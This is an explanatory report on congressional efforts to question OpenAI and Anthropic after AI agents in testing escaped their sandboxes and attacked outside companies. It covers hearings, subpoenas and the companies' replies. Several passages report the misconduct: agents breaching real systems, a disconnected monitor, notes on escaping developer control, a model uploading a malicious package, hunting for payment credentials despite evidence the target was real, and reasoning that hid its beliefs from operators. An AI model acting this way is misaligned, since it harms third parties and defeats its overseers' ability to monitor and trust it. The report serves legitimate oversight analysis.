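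Anthropic's statements strengthen the letter's argument. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company described "a failure of operational security" and wrote that it had largely relied on a single layer of defense where it needed several. It had reviewed only a sample of most evaluation logs, and only after the fact.

Irregular may share the blame, or carry most of it. It usually had 48 to 72 hours to complete a round of tests, which may help explain the lapse but doesn't excuse it. It attributed the clash of names to "human oversight," to a website too obscure to notice, and to new websites that can appear after engineers design a test. Woodward observed that the first explanation implies a faulty process, the second an unavoidable limitation and the third bad timing, and that only one can be the real cause. A court would care a great deal which one it was. Justin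 Elze, chief technology officer of the security consultancy TrustedSec, said of Irregular's trouble monitoring its logs, "Seems like a problem you would have solved before offering your testing services."

OpenAI may not have been careless when its models first escaped on May 26, because it had tested its sandbox and they got out through flaws that nobody knew about. But after that date, some of its employees had seen models on the internet. Even if OpenAI's leaders did not understand the problem, that may not help the company much in court, since judges often treat what employees learn at work as known to the company.

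In his follow-up letter to Altman, Casar (2026) wrote that OpenAI allowed evaluations to continue after both the June 27 and the July 5 alerts. That is right about June 27 but less fair about July 5, because the security team blocked a known route to administrator access, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected server before testing resumed.

OpenAI has since told staff to pause a run after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That sounds like an easy precaution, though American courts generally don't accept later improvements as proof of earlier negligence.

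Even so, the public facts can't settle the question. Nobody outside the companies knows which of them had agreed to check Irregular's internet connection, or whether anyone passed on the May sightings at OpenAI. No victim has published a figure for its losses, and some had weak security, which could reduce any damages. There is also no settled standard of care for testing AI agents, since Anthropic wrote its list of good practices for testing partners only after the incidents. Executives could fill some of these gaps at a hearing, but only a court can find a company legally negligent.

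### The jobs paragraph

The signers then wrote that "AI CEOs have predicted" unemployment at levels not seen since the Great Depression. Only one such forecast is easy to identify. In May 2025, Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years, according to *The Big Tech Oligarchs War Against Workers* (2025), a report by the minority staff of the Senate's labor committee (HELP). Casar's office named only Amodei when it made the same claim on August 7. Altman has discussed giving the public a stake in OpenAI, but that is not an unemployment forecast.

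US unemployment peaked at about 25% in 1933, so even the top of Amodei's range falls short of the worst of the Depression. The signers' wording was looser, but it holds for only the upper part of the range. A rate of 20% would be the worst since the 1930s, while 10% would be a bad recession but below the 10.8% reached in 1982 and the nearly 15% reached in April 2020. Amodei's period runs until May 2030, so it is too early to call the forecast wrong.

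The evidence for the threat to "millions" of workers is even weaker. The Senate staff report estimates that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million jobs within ten years, but that figure came from asking ChatGPT to assess job descriptions, which is a poor basis for a national forecast.

The letter's claim that companies have begun laying off workers "citing adoption of AI" is better supported. In June 2026, the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee (2026) reported that AI was cited as a factor in 54,694 job losses in 2025, just under 5% of the more than 1.1 million cuts announced. The true share could be lower or higher, because employers may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway or may not disclose its role. For 2026, Casar's office mentioned layoffs at technology companies, law firms and banks but gave no total.

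Members of Congress have been trying to get better data on how AI affects jobs. Foushee and Casar proposed a federal study of jobs that AI has created, destroyed or changed. A bill from Rep. Steven Horsford would make large employers report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor (Office of Rep. Steven Horsford, *Horsford Introduces Legislation to Protect Workers from AI-Driven Layoffs*, 2026). GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* describes the risks of overreacting, which could waste money, and of preparing too little, which could leave workers without help.

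### The August 7 bill

Casar's own proposal is the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, H.R. 10044, which would tax large AI companies and use the money to create jobs. MLex's *US House Democrats introduce bill to tax AI companies, offset layoffs* (2026) reported the bill on the evening of August 6, and Casar's office announced it the next day.

Each company would calculate its tax two ways and pay the larger amount. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives the starting rates: 2% of the value of tokens, the small units of data that AI models process, and 3% of revenue from AI services and certain dealings with affiliated companies. A company with $10 billion in taxable AI revenue would owe at least $300 million. It would owe more under the token tax only if its tokens were worth more than $15 billion, which might happen if it used its own models heavily or sold access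 cheaply.

These rates apply while unemployment is at or below 5% and rise with unemployment above that. According to PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, the bill measures unemployment slightly more broadly than usual, also counting people who have given up looking for work. The Department of Labor would run a new Work Protection Administration, which has the same initials as the Works Progress Administration, the 1930s jobs program. The new agency would give grants to states, local governments, tribes, schools and nonprofits to hire people for work such as child care and housing. The jobs would have to offer at least 30 hours a week, health coverage and 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave.

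Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University, defended the bill as a kind of insurance, arguing that if Silicon Valley is wrong about job losses, the tax "will raise little revenue" (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). That isn't quite right, because the starting rates apply even when unemployment is low. The tax would still raise a lot of money if AI companies sold a great deal without putting many people out of work.

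Amodei has similarly suggested that the government could take 3% of the revenue from the use of AI models and redistribute it. The bill's tax on revenue starts at the same rate. Fortune asked Anthropic and OpenAI whether they supported the proposed taxes, and neither replied. A hearing would be a good place to ask again. The best argument for including jobs in the request is that the executives have made striking statements about unemployment, and Congress could ask them what they would do about it.

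On balance, though, the jobs paragraph makes the request less focused. The signers wanted hearings "immediately" because of events in the previous three weeks, and nothing comparable had happened to employment. House members usually get five minutes each to question witnesses, so every question about unemployment would leave less time to ask about the break-ins. Chief executives might well prefer to talk about the economy. Many of the same members also wrote to Amodei that day seeking precise answers, and none of their 17 numbered questions was about jobs.

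Republicans had worked with Democrats on each subject separately. Ogles joined Ramirez in questioning OpenAI, and James Moylan of Guam joined Horsford's bill on layoffs. Combining the two subjects, days after announcing a new tax on AI companies, also made it easier for Johnson to treat the request as part of a progressive economic program.

### Has Congress failed, and are the executives the right witnesses?

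"Completely failed to respond" is an exaggeration if responding includes bills, briefings and hearings. Ramirez had taken part in a June hearing and in the August 3 request to OpenAI, and Casar had just introduced a bill. Members of both parties had also proposed letting the government order the shutdown of dangerous AI systems. The signers should have written that no federal law had set safety rules for testing advanced models, which was true and may be what they meant.

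The final step, calling for the chief executives to testify under oath, is only partly convincing. Altman and Amodei could explain how much risk their companies accept for the sake of speed, and only they could make commitments on their companies' behalf. A Republican committee chairman, Andrew Garbarino of New York, sent Amodei the 2025 invitation to testify, according to the Washington Examiner's *House committee invites Anthropic CEO to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack*. But the chief executives probably know less than their staff about what went wrong. The signers did not ask to hear from the people who could best explain OpenAI's failure: the team that saw the message board in May and the employees who let the test continue on June 27.

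## Who can make a chief executive testify, and what does an oath add?

The chair of almost any relevant House committee could have called a hearing and subpoenaed Altman and Amodei without Johnson's permission. Democrats could also have forced a subpoena with the help of a few Republicans. The Next Web's headline about the letter, which ended "Only Mike Johnson can make it happen," is therefore too simple. Johnson's position matters most if a witness defies a subpoena, because only the full House can enforce one.

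### How a hearing comes about

Committee chairs generally control the schedule and agenda of hearings, according to *House Committee Hearings* (2025), a guide by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service. No House rule lets the Speaker order a chair to hold a hearing, so Johnson's influence over chairs is political. He leads their party, has more votes than anyone else on the panel that nominates them, and largely decides which of their bills reach the House floor.

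Johnson could also ask the House to create a select committee, a temporary panel for one subject. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) describes this as a way to handle issues that several committees share. It was therefore reasonable for Casar and colleagues to write to Johnson. They urged him to work with the committees, which describes the procedure more accurately than the headline did.

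A hearing could not normally be held "immediately," because a chair must give a week's public notice. Under that rule, a hearing announced on August 10 could have taken place on August 17 at the earliest. The chair and the ranking member can agree to shorten the notice for good cause, and a committee can vote to waive it. The August recess was inconvenient but not a legal obstacle, since House committees can hold hearings while the House is away.

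Under the rules summarized in the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025), a committee must open its hearings to the public unless its members vote to close them on limited grounds, such as national security. The signers therefore did not need to ask for open hearings. A chair who prefers to keep the companies' answers private can ask for a closed briefing instead. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had already given the House Homeland Security Committee one in 2026.

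### Which committee?

Several committees could claim the subject, but a committee can compel testimony only on matters that the House has assigned to it. In *United States v. Rumely* (1953), the Supreme Court sided with a witness who had refused to give information to a committee set up to investigate lobbying, because his work fell outside that subject.

Combining hacking and jobs in one request creates another problem. If the Homeland Security Committee subpoenaed Amodei about the break-ins, he could argue that he did not have to answer questions about unemployment. Two committees could avoid this by holding a joint hearing.

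The table lists the most likely committees. Its last column comes from the Congressional Research Service's *A Survey of House and Senate Committee Rules on Subpoenas* (2026).

| Committee | Claim to the subject | What the chair owes the ranking member before issuing a subpoena |
|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security | Cybersecurity | Notice, and 24 hours' consultation where practicable |
| Oversight and Government Reform | Can investigate almost anything | Nothing |
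| Energy and Commerce | Commerce, consumer protection, health | Notice, and 72 hours' consultation where practicable |
| Education and Workforce | Employment | Notice, and 24 hours' consultation where practicable |
| Science, Space, and Technology | Research and technical standards | Notice, and 24 hours' consultation where practicable |
| Judiciary | Criminal law, including computer crime | Consultation and a draft copy a day ahead, except in emergencies |

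None of these ranking members can veto a subpoena. The power to issue one belongs to the chair of the full committee. When Andy Ogles and Ramirez asked OpenAI for a briefing, Ogles could not have subpoenaed Altman on his own because he chairs only a subcommittee, but Andrew Garbarino, the chairman of the Homeland Security Committee, could have.

The Senate could also have subpoenaed the executives. Most Senate committee chairs need the ranking member's agreement or a committee vote to issue a subpoena, but Rand Paul of Kentucky, who chairs the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, can issue one alone after 72 hours' notice.

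### From invitation to subpoena

Committees almost always start with an invitation. In its November letter to Amodei, the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) wrote "we request that you testify" and gave him a date, a room and a deadline for confirming, but he was free to decline.

A subpoena removes the freedom to decline, at least in principle. The recipient generally can't ask a court to cancel it in advance, and must comply, negotiate or refuse. Someone who refuses can raise objections only when Congress tries to enforce the subpoena.

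Enforcement takes a vote of the full House, and Congress has three methods:

- **Criminal contempt.** The House refers the witness to the Justice Department for prosecution. Willfully defying a subpoena is a misdemeanor punishable by one to twelve months in jail and a fine of up to $100,000.
- **A civil lawsuit.** The House asks a federal court to order the witness to comply. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, considers this potentially more reliable because it does not depend on the Justice Department.
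- **Inherent contempt.** The House sends its sergeant at arms to detain the witness. Congress has not done this since the 1930s.

Todd Garvey, a lawyer at the Congressional Research Service, told a House subcommittee that Congress had rarely in its history used prosecution or lawsuits to enforce subpoenas (Garvey, 2021). Prosecution also depends on the administration in office. The Justice Department declined to prosecute Merrick Garland, then the attorney general, after the House referred him for contempt (Congressional Research Service, 2025). But Steve Bannon and Peter Navarro, former advisers to President Trump, each served four months in prison in 2024 for defying House subpoenas.

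Chief executives have weaker grounds for resisting than Garland did because they cannot claim to be protecting a president's confidential communications. They would also have to explain an arrest warrant or a lawsuit to investors and customers. I expect most would appear long before either happened.

### What the minority can do

Any three members of a committee can ask its chair in writing for a special meeting. The chair then has three days to schedule one. If the chair does nothing, a majority of the whole committee can call the meeting, which Democrats can't do without Republican help.

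Democrats have a firmer right once a hearing is under way. If most of a committee's minority members request it before the hearing ends, they can call their own witnesses for at least one day. A second guide, *House Committee Hearings* (2025), explains that members rarely invoke this "minority witness rule" because the majority usually agrees to invite some of the minority's witnesses.

The rule would have helped with half of what the signers wanted. Independent AI experts would probably have accepted an invitation, but Altman and Amodei could have declined, and the committee would not have had to subpoena them. Even if they had come, the chair would have decided whether to swear them in. The rule also applies only if the majority holds a hearing on the subject. Ramirez's subcommittee had held one on AI and cybersecurity on June 4, but that was more than a month before the attack on Hugging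 Face.

Democrats' most forceful option is to move for a subpoena during a committee meeting or hearing. The committee can vote to issue one even where the chair can do so alone. More than half of its members must be present for the vote, but Democrats can win if enough Republicans are absent or change sides.

### Two subpoena votes in 2025

On June 5, 2025, Democrats on the House Oversight Committee moved to subpoena Elon Musk, who had recently left his role in the Trump administration, during a hearing on the government's use of AI. Republicans tabled the motion by a vote of 21 to 20, which killed it without a vote on the subpoena. Axios' *GOP blocks Democrats' latest effort to subpoena Musk* reports that far more Democrats than Republicans had come to the hearing. Nancy Mace of South Carolina, who was presiding, held the vote open for about 20 minutes while her party gathered its members.

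Democrats would have won 21 to 20 if one Republican had changed sides. One more Republican absence would have produced a 20 to 20 tie, which would have defeated the motion to table, but the subpoena would then have failed on the same tie. An earlier attempt in February failed 19 to 20 with Ro Khanna absent, and his vote would only have produced a tie.

Seven weeks later, on July 23, Democrats won an 8 to 2 vote in an Oversight subcommittee to subpoena the Justice Department's files on Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and sex offender. Summer Lee of Pennsylvania, who later signed the letter to Johnson, made the motion. Three Republicans, Mace, Scott Perry of Pennsylvania and Brian Jack of Georgia, joined the five Democrats, according to Bloomberg Government's *Republicans Join Democrat-Led Motion to Subpoena Epstein Records* (2025). Five Republicans voted, so the motion needed only one of them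 to pass. The committee's Republican chairman, James Comer of Kentucky, issued the subpoena on August 5.

Attendance nearly decided the Musk vote, but the Epstein motion passed because many Republican voters were also demanding the files. AI falls somewhere between these two cases. Even for Ogles, voting with Democrats to compel Altman to testify would be a much bigger step than asking for a briefing.

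The signers were well placed to try, since eight of the nineteen were on the Oversight Committee when this Congress began in 2025: Ansari, Casar, Crockett, Khanna, Lee, Lynch, Norton and Tlaib. Norton is a delegate but can vote in committee. Ramirez could make the same motion in the Homeland Security Committee after returning from leave. Even a failed motion would put each member's position on record, which a letter to the Speaker does not.

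### What the oath adds

A hearing would not necessarily have put the executives under oath. Under the House Oversight Committee's rules (2025), the presiding member "may" swear in witnesses, and House rules also leave the choice to the chair.

Under federal law, a witness under oath commits perjury by willfully saying something important to the matter at hand that he does not believe is true. The maximum penalty is five years in prison. A separate law makes it a crime to lie to Congress even when not under oath, usually with the same maximum penalty. That law also covers hiding an important fact through a trick or scheme.

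An oath adds less than it seems to, because a separate law already covers false unsworn statements. That law applies only to an "investigation or review" under a committee's authority, however, and a lawyer could argue that a general hearing on AI policy is neither. The oath's main legal value is that perjury has no such limit, provided that enough members are present to take testimony, which in the House means at least two.

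Casar and his colleagues wrote to Altman and Amodei as individual members, not on behalf of a committee, so a false answer to their letters would probably not have been a crime under the law on unsworn statements. That law can apply to false answers given to a committee's investigators.

An oath also does little against evasion. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court held that a literally true answer is not perjury, even if it misleads. The questioner has to notice the evasion and follow up. For example, a chief executive asked when his company learned of forbidden internet access could truthfully give the date he himself was told, and a member with five minutes for questions might not notice the difference.

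Threats of prosecution can make witnesses say less. In *The Risky Fifth* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring describes how the House Judiciary Committee referred former special prosecutor Jack Smith for prosecution in July 2026, based on a single passage from an hours-long deposition. Lawyers for Altman or Amodei would have seen that news less than three weeks before the letter to Johnson and advised their clients to keep their answers short.

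### What a witness may decline to say

The Fifth Amendment lets a witness before Congress refuse to give answers that could help convict him of a state or federal crime. He generally has to claim this right question by question, and after admitting an incriminating fact he can't use it to withhold further details on the same subject, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Fifth Amendment Privilege Against Self-Incrimination* (2026). Anthony Fauci, the former government infectious-disease expert, invoked the right more than 100 times in three hours before a Senate committee on July 29, 2026.

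The right against self-incrimination does not excuse a witness from appearing. Ralph de la Torre, the former chief executive of the bankrupt hospital company Steward Health Care, refused to attend a Senate hearing in September 2024, and the committee voted 20 to 0 to hold him in contempt. On July 31, ten days before the letter to Johnson, a federal appeals court ruled against him, writing that he should have claimed his right at the hearing. Nearly two years after he failed to appear, the court still described a contempt prosecution as a possibility.

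The Fifth Amendment might be of limited use to the AI executives. It does not protect anyone from a lawsuit, and negligence, which the signers asked about, is usually a matter for civil courts. Still, Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement, so a cautious lawyer might see some criminal risk. A committee could overcome a refusal to testify by obtaining a court order granting immunity, which takes a two-thirds vote of the committee or a majority vote of the House. Immunity could damage a later criminal case, because prosecutors could not use the testimony against the witness except for perjury or similar offenses.

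OpenAI and Anthropic could not use the Fifth Amendment to keep their logs from a committee, because courts do not extend the right against self-incrimination to companies. They might instead cite trade secrets or confidential legal advice, but committees generally decide for themselves whether to respect those claims.

### What earlier appearances produced

Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on May 16, 2023. *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, 2023) records questions about privacy, elections and whether people harmed by AI should be able to sue. Altman proposed that a new agency license the most capable AI models. The Judiciary Committee usually swears in its witnesses, so he had probably answered questions under oath three years before the letter's signers asked for sworn testimony.

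Two years later, on May 8, 2025, he told the Senate Commerce Committee that he wanted a single "light touch" federal framework, as Brown (2025) reported in *OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman testifies on AI competition in Senate hearing*. He appeared with executives from Microsoft, the chipmaker AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave, and all four asked for policies that would help AI projects. Brown described the tone as low-key, with some joking between the parties. Together, the two hearings are a useful public record of how Altman's position changed, but they were about policy and did not investigate OpenAI's conduct.

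Amodei testified before the same Senate Judiciary subcommittee in July 2023, alongside the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. That hearing combined a chief executive with independent experts, the mix that the House Democrats later requested.

The closest precedent for a hearing about a particular incident was the December 17, 2025 hearing on Chinese state hackers' use of Claude. CyberScoop's *Congress calls on Anthropic CEO to testify on Chinese Claude espionage campaign* reported that the House Homeland Security Committee had invited Amodei, Google Cloud chief executive Thomas Kurian, and Eddy Zervigon, who ran the security company Quantum Xchange. But in *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), the committee asked only for "representatives from each company."

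Of the three invited chief executives, only Zervigon came. According to the witness list for *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2025), Anthropic sent Logan Graham instead of Amodei. Graham is the head of the company's Frontier Red Team, which tests Claude for dangerous abilities. Google sent Royal Hansen, a vice president for security.

Graham may well have been the better witness on how the hackers used Claude. But members mostly discussed a report Anthropic had already published, according to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*. The House Homeland Security Committee's printed transcript lists one written follow-up question for him, from James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat.

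### Hearings, documents and investigations

These appearances suggest that a hearing alone would not have told the public much about why the companies missed the break-ins. The METR and Redwood researchers learned far more about the agents' behavior from over a thousand logs than members could have learned by questioning Altman for an afternoon. Documents also help members notice when an answer is incomplete. But a request was not enough to obtain them, as neither company released the logs that Casar and his colleagues asked for, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026).

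A committee could subpoena evidence that outside investigators did not get, such as evidence of who inside OpenAI had known what. Its staff could also question the employees involved by taking depositions, which are private interviews under oath. In this Congress, every standing House committee except Rules can take depositions. The *Oversight Manual* notes that witnesses may be more candid in private and that depositions help staff learn which witnesses know the facts before a public hearing.

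The executives should testify last, after staff have read the logs and interviewed the people who ran the tests. Altman and Amodei could then explain decisions that the documents had already established, and say publicly what they would do differently. The Oversight Committee's rules allow each party up to 30 minutes of continuous questioning, by members or staff, which would suit a detailed inquiry much better than five-minute turns.

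## What did the lawmakers ask the companies directly, and what did they get?

In the August 10 letters that Casar and Matsui led, lawmakers asked OpenAI 23 numbered questions and Anthropic 17, more than half of them in several parts. They asked both companies to answer and publish their logs by August 24. Both companies replied, though they had no legal duty to, and Casar told both that their answers were insufficient.

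### What they asked

The two letters overlap heavily. In both, Casar and colleagues asked when each test began, when the models got into other companies' systems, and when the developer found out and told the victims. They asked how the developer had monitored the models, whether any model had ever disabled or evaded that monitoring, and whether anyone had warned the developer beforehand. They also asked what the models were trying to achieve and requested the instructions and scoring rules the testers had given them. Finally, they asked which internal rules decided when the developer had to tell its leaders, the victims or the government about an incident, and whether it had followed those rules.

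The drafters evidently used one letter as a template for the other. They asked Anthropic whether "this forthcoming model" would undergo new safety tests, although they had not mentioned a forthcoming Anthropic model. The phrase makes sense only in the letter to Altman, where it refers to a model OpenAI was reportedly about to preview at the White House.

The most useful question is probably one that appears in both letters. Members asked how many times in the past year a model used inside the company had exceeded its authorized limits, for example by reaching a system it had no permission to use, obtaining credentials or changing its own permissions, and how many of those events the company had disclosed to anyone. The public knew about only a handful of cases, most of which had hurt an outsider. A total would show whether such cases were rare or a few of many.

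In the same question, members asked which internal systems would let a compromised model influence the training or safety testing of a future one. A model with that access could pass its faults on to its successor or hide them from testers. But a complete public answer would show attackers which systems to target, so a closed briefing would be better for this part.

Other questions went to only one company. Members asked OpenAI whether any model had tried to weaken the company's control over later models, because Reuters had reported that an agent left notes on how agents could free themselves from OpenAI's constraints. They also asked about a Reuters report that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests, which Rozen identified as one of the letter's main points.

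In their sharpest question to OpenAI, members asked what it would do to comply with its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for rating how dangerous a model is and choosing safeguards, now that its models had spent days attacking another company. According to the members, OpenAI acknowledged in February 2026 that it had no robust tests for "long-range autonomy," roughly a model's ability to pursue a goal by itself for a long time. The same month, it released a model that it rated as high risk for hacking, and left out certain safeguards against misbehavior on the grounds that the model lacked long-range autonomy. If this account is right, OpenAI left out those safeguards without a reliable way to measure the ability it said the model lacked.

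The questions specific to Anthropic were about Irregular, money and motive. Members asked whether Anthropic had checked Irregular's test environment and why Irregular had not noticed the break-ins. They also asked for details of Anthropic's statement that Claude had "tried and failed" to get real money.

Members also asked both chief executives whether they would commit to safeguards that "guarantee" no repeat, which no careful engineer could promise. In the same item, they asked whether, before such safeguards existed, the companies would keep pursuing AI that could recursively improve itself, meaning AI that helps build better AI, which then does the same. This second question deserved an answer, since a company can at least state its policy.

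### What the companies answered

Anthropic replied on August 24, the day of the deadline, and OpenAI replied a week late, on August 31. Rep. Greg Casar responded to both companies on September 2 and gave them until September 15 to answer in full. His office published the responses in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026).

OpenAI mostly referred members to already public material: its talk at the Black Hat conference, its August 26 technical report, the METR and Redwood investigation, and reports by Hugging Face and by JFrog, which makes the Artifactory software that OpenAI's models had exploited. Casar objected that giving "hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access is not public release." He also pointed out that the investigators had used AI to assist their analysis and could not rule out errors in it.

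That objection is fair about the logs but less fair about everything OpenAI had provided, because Casar took most of his description of the attack from those reports, including the number of agents, the May 26 breach and the missed alerts. Several of the August 10 questions had asked for this information.

The gaps Casar listed are still substantial. OpenAI mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" in a footnote but did not describe or count them. It neither confirmed nor denied reports that monitoring had been disconnected, and it did not say how it had classified the models under its Preparedness Framework. Casar also wanted to know what happened to the credentials and data the agents took.

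Casar was harsher about Anthropic, writing that it had failed to fully answer most of the questions and had ignored those about earlier warnings and about unauthorized actions in the past year. He also asked which period, models and types of test the 141,006 reviewed runs covered, and whether Anthropic could now say that its three incidents were the only ones.

A week later, Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident. It had found the overlooked group of runs at some point in August, so it may or may not have known about them when it answered on August 24. Members had asked on August 10 what basis Anthropic had for assuring anyone that "no comparable incident remains undiscovered," and the overlooked runs showed that its basis was poor.

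The table shows where the main requests stood on September 2, based on what the companies had published and on Casar's account of their replies to members.

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Publication of the logs | Not done | Not done |
| Timeline | Partly answered | Mostly answered in the technical report |
| Monitoring during the incidents | Partly answered | Partly answered; nothing on the reported disconnections |
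| Earlier warnings | Unanswered | Partly answered, with a list of internal alerts |
| Unauthorized actions in the past year | Unanswered | Unanswered |
| The models' objectives | Partly answered; few results from its experiments | Mostly answered by the outside researchers |
| Instructions given to the models | Partly answered | Described but not released |
| Self-improving AI | Unanswered | Unanswered |
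| Reporting to government | Not fully answered | Unanswered; OpenAI named no agency |

Casar used OpenAI's conduct to put pressure on Anthropic. He wrote that OpenAI had isolated the research model that led its attack and held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards. He asked whether Anthropic would hold back comparable runs until METR had finished its review.

Anthropic had in effect already answered no in its August 31 post, which Casar cited. The company said it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks, for several weeks. Most of that training had since resumed, but some of the riskiest parts were still on hold. Anthropic had also paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and then restarted them under new rules.

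The same post answers a small part of the question about unauthorized actions. Anthropic had searched the logs of recent internal tests and found no model that had broken out of its test environment. It found that models had exploited several configuration mistakes, though none had compromised an outside system. Members had asked for a number that covered a full year and included everyday use inside the company as well as tests.

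### Question 16: does a model believe what it writes?

Question 16 to Anthropic was the most technical in either letter, and it had the clearest result. In it, members challenged Anthropic's July explanation that Claude had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. Casar and colleagues wrote that the published evidence seemed to be the models' own reasoning text, and asked what made that text reliable enough to support the conclusion.

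If Claude sincerely thought it was in a simulation, Anthropic could mostly fix the problem by disconnecting its tests from the internet. If Claude had good evidence that its targets were real and went ahead anyway, part of the fault lies in the model, and other models trained in similar ways may have the same fault.

The members cited a 2025 paper by Anthropic researchers, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. The researchers put hints about the answers into test questions, and models often used a hint without mentioning it in their written reasoning. A sentence such as "this must be a simulation" is therefore evidence about why a model acted, but it may leave out the real reason.

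Members suggested four kinds of test that don't depend on taking the model's word:

- **Activation probes**, which look for a particular idea, such as "this is real," in the numbers a model computes internally.
- **Interpretability tools** more generally, which try to translate that internal activity into something people can read.
- **Classifiers for evaluation awareness**, which estimate whether a model thinks that someone is testing it.
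- **Counterfactual re-runs**, the kind of restart with edited evidence that Anthropic later tried on Mythos 5.

The last of these is the most direct. If the belief in a simulation caused the attack, evidence against a simulation should make the attack less likely.

Anthropic mentioned follow-up experiments in its August 24 answer but gave few results. It published the results at length on September 9. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 just before it committed to uploading its malicious package, and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at around 45%.

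A second experiment tested whether Mythos 5 could recognize evidence that it was dealing with real systems. The researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the original run, one at a time and without the history. With no task to finish, the copies classified 79% of the pieces as coming from real systems. During the run itself, the model had clearly stated this only three times, in about 1% of its actions.

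The researchers also interrupted the run to question the model. In one case, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was going ahead despite that chance, it called the figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1% or 2% at most. Across all such exchanges, it went back to claiming full certainty 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time. It admitted possible harm 27% of the time when the researchers described the question as a private note that its operators wouldn't read, and 13% of the time when they didn't.

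Interpretability tools gave weaker results. One tool turns a model's internal activity into short written descriptions. Those descriptions suggested "this is real" in 44 of the 234 actions where the model's text described the environment as simulated. Such tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic did not treat this result as decisive.

None of this proves that Mythos 5 knowingly lied. When the researchers inserted a line stating plainly that the host was on the public internet, it never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. Its beliefs did affect its actions, but it needed near-certainty to stop and very little evidence to continue.

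The members' question also fit some models better than others. Claude Opus 4.7 relied only on the assumption that it had permission, never on the idea of a simulation. A notice that access was forbidden cut the share of replays in which the model engaged the target from about 69% to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero.

When Anthropic withdrew its July explanation, it admitted that it had relied "solely on what Claude said it believed." The members had used the company's own research to identify this weakness within 11 days of the July report. It is less clear whether they caused the reversal, since Anthropic's scientists could easily have thought of the same objection, and the experiments were under way by August 24.

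The experiments also bear on question 3, in which members asked what would have been required to halt each incident. Reminding Mythos 5 which systems were in scope stopped it in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since. The unreleased research model gave up every time when researchers told it soon after its target had shut down that it could end a broken task without penalty. Both measures are simple and testers could have used them in July, though they're less dependable than disconnecting a cable.

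### The dispute over the logs

Anthropic released the full log of the Mythos 5 incident with these results, "so others can build on our analysis." The release came a week after Casar complained about the missing logs and six days before his new deadline. The log covers one of the seven runs in Anthropic's four incidents, the one that worried the company most.

The accompanying assessment also explains the attempts to get money, which were part of a long effort to register an email address. Mythos 5 needed a phone number to register, and to buy one it tried credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency. It also entered a standard test card number on a real payment page, apparently thinking the page was fake. These attempts all failed, and it eventually found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked.

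Casar had asked for a report as detailed as OpenAI's, with a complete timeline and the results of the experiments. Anthropic provided the results, but its timeline is less complete because its charts number each model's actions, up to 1,881 for Mythos 5, without giving the time of day.

Neither of Casar's September letters mentions either company giving a reason for withholding the logs. The closest thing to a reason is Anthropic's general statement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it "could be useful to malicious actors" and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

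Some of that plausibly applies to these logs. They contain working attacks on real companies, some of which may not have fixed every weakness, as well as stolen credentials and the personal data of people who had nothing to do with the tests. OpenAI would have far more to check, with some 1,200 agents and tens of thousands of messages. But Anthropic's release shows a developer can publish at least one such log. It would be reasonable to ask both companies to go through the rest and explain what they leave out.

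Casar wanted outsiders to be able to test Anthropic's assurances about its public safeguards, but the logs alone would not allow this. An outsider would also have to run the logs through those safeguards and see which actions they blocked. Anthropic did this itself, with mixed results. It had success with Claude Fable 5's filters, but the filters that check the actions of its programming agent, Claude Code, would have blocked only two of the three July incidents. Only someone with access to the company's systems can properly repeat the test.

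### Outside assessors

Both companies let such people in during the autumn. Their main purpose was to assess the risks of current and future models. Neither company presented this work as a reply to Casar, but it relates to several of his questions.

METR's investigation of the four Anthropic incidents comes closest to what the lawmakers asked for. Casar had asked Anthropic to publish METR's findings in full and to name a date. When Anthropic announced the agreement, it gave no date and said METR could have as much time as it thought necessary.

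On October 15, Anthropic announced a second, broader arrangement with METR. Six METR employees received workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools, much like Anthropic's own staff. They can publish their conclusions without a company veto, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and narrower rights to publish. Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face.

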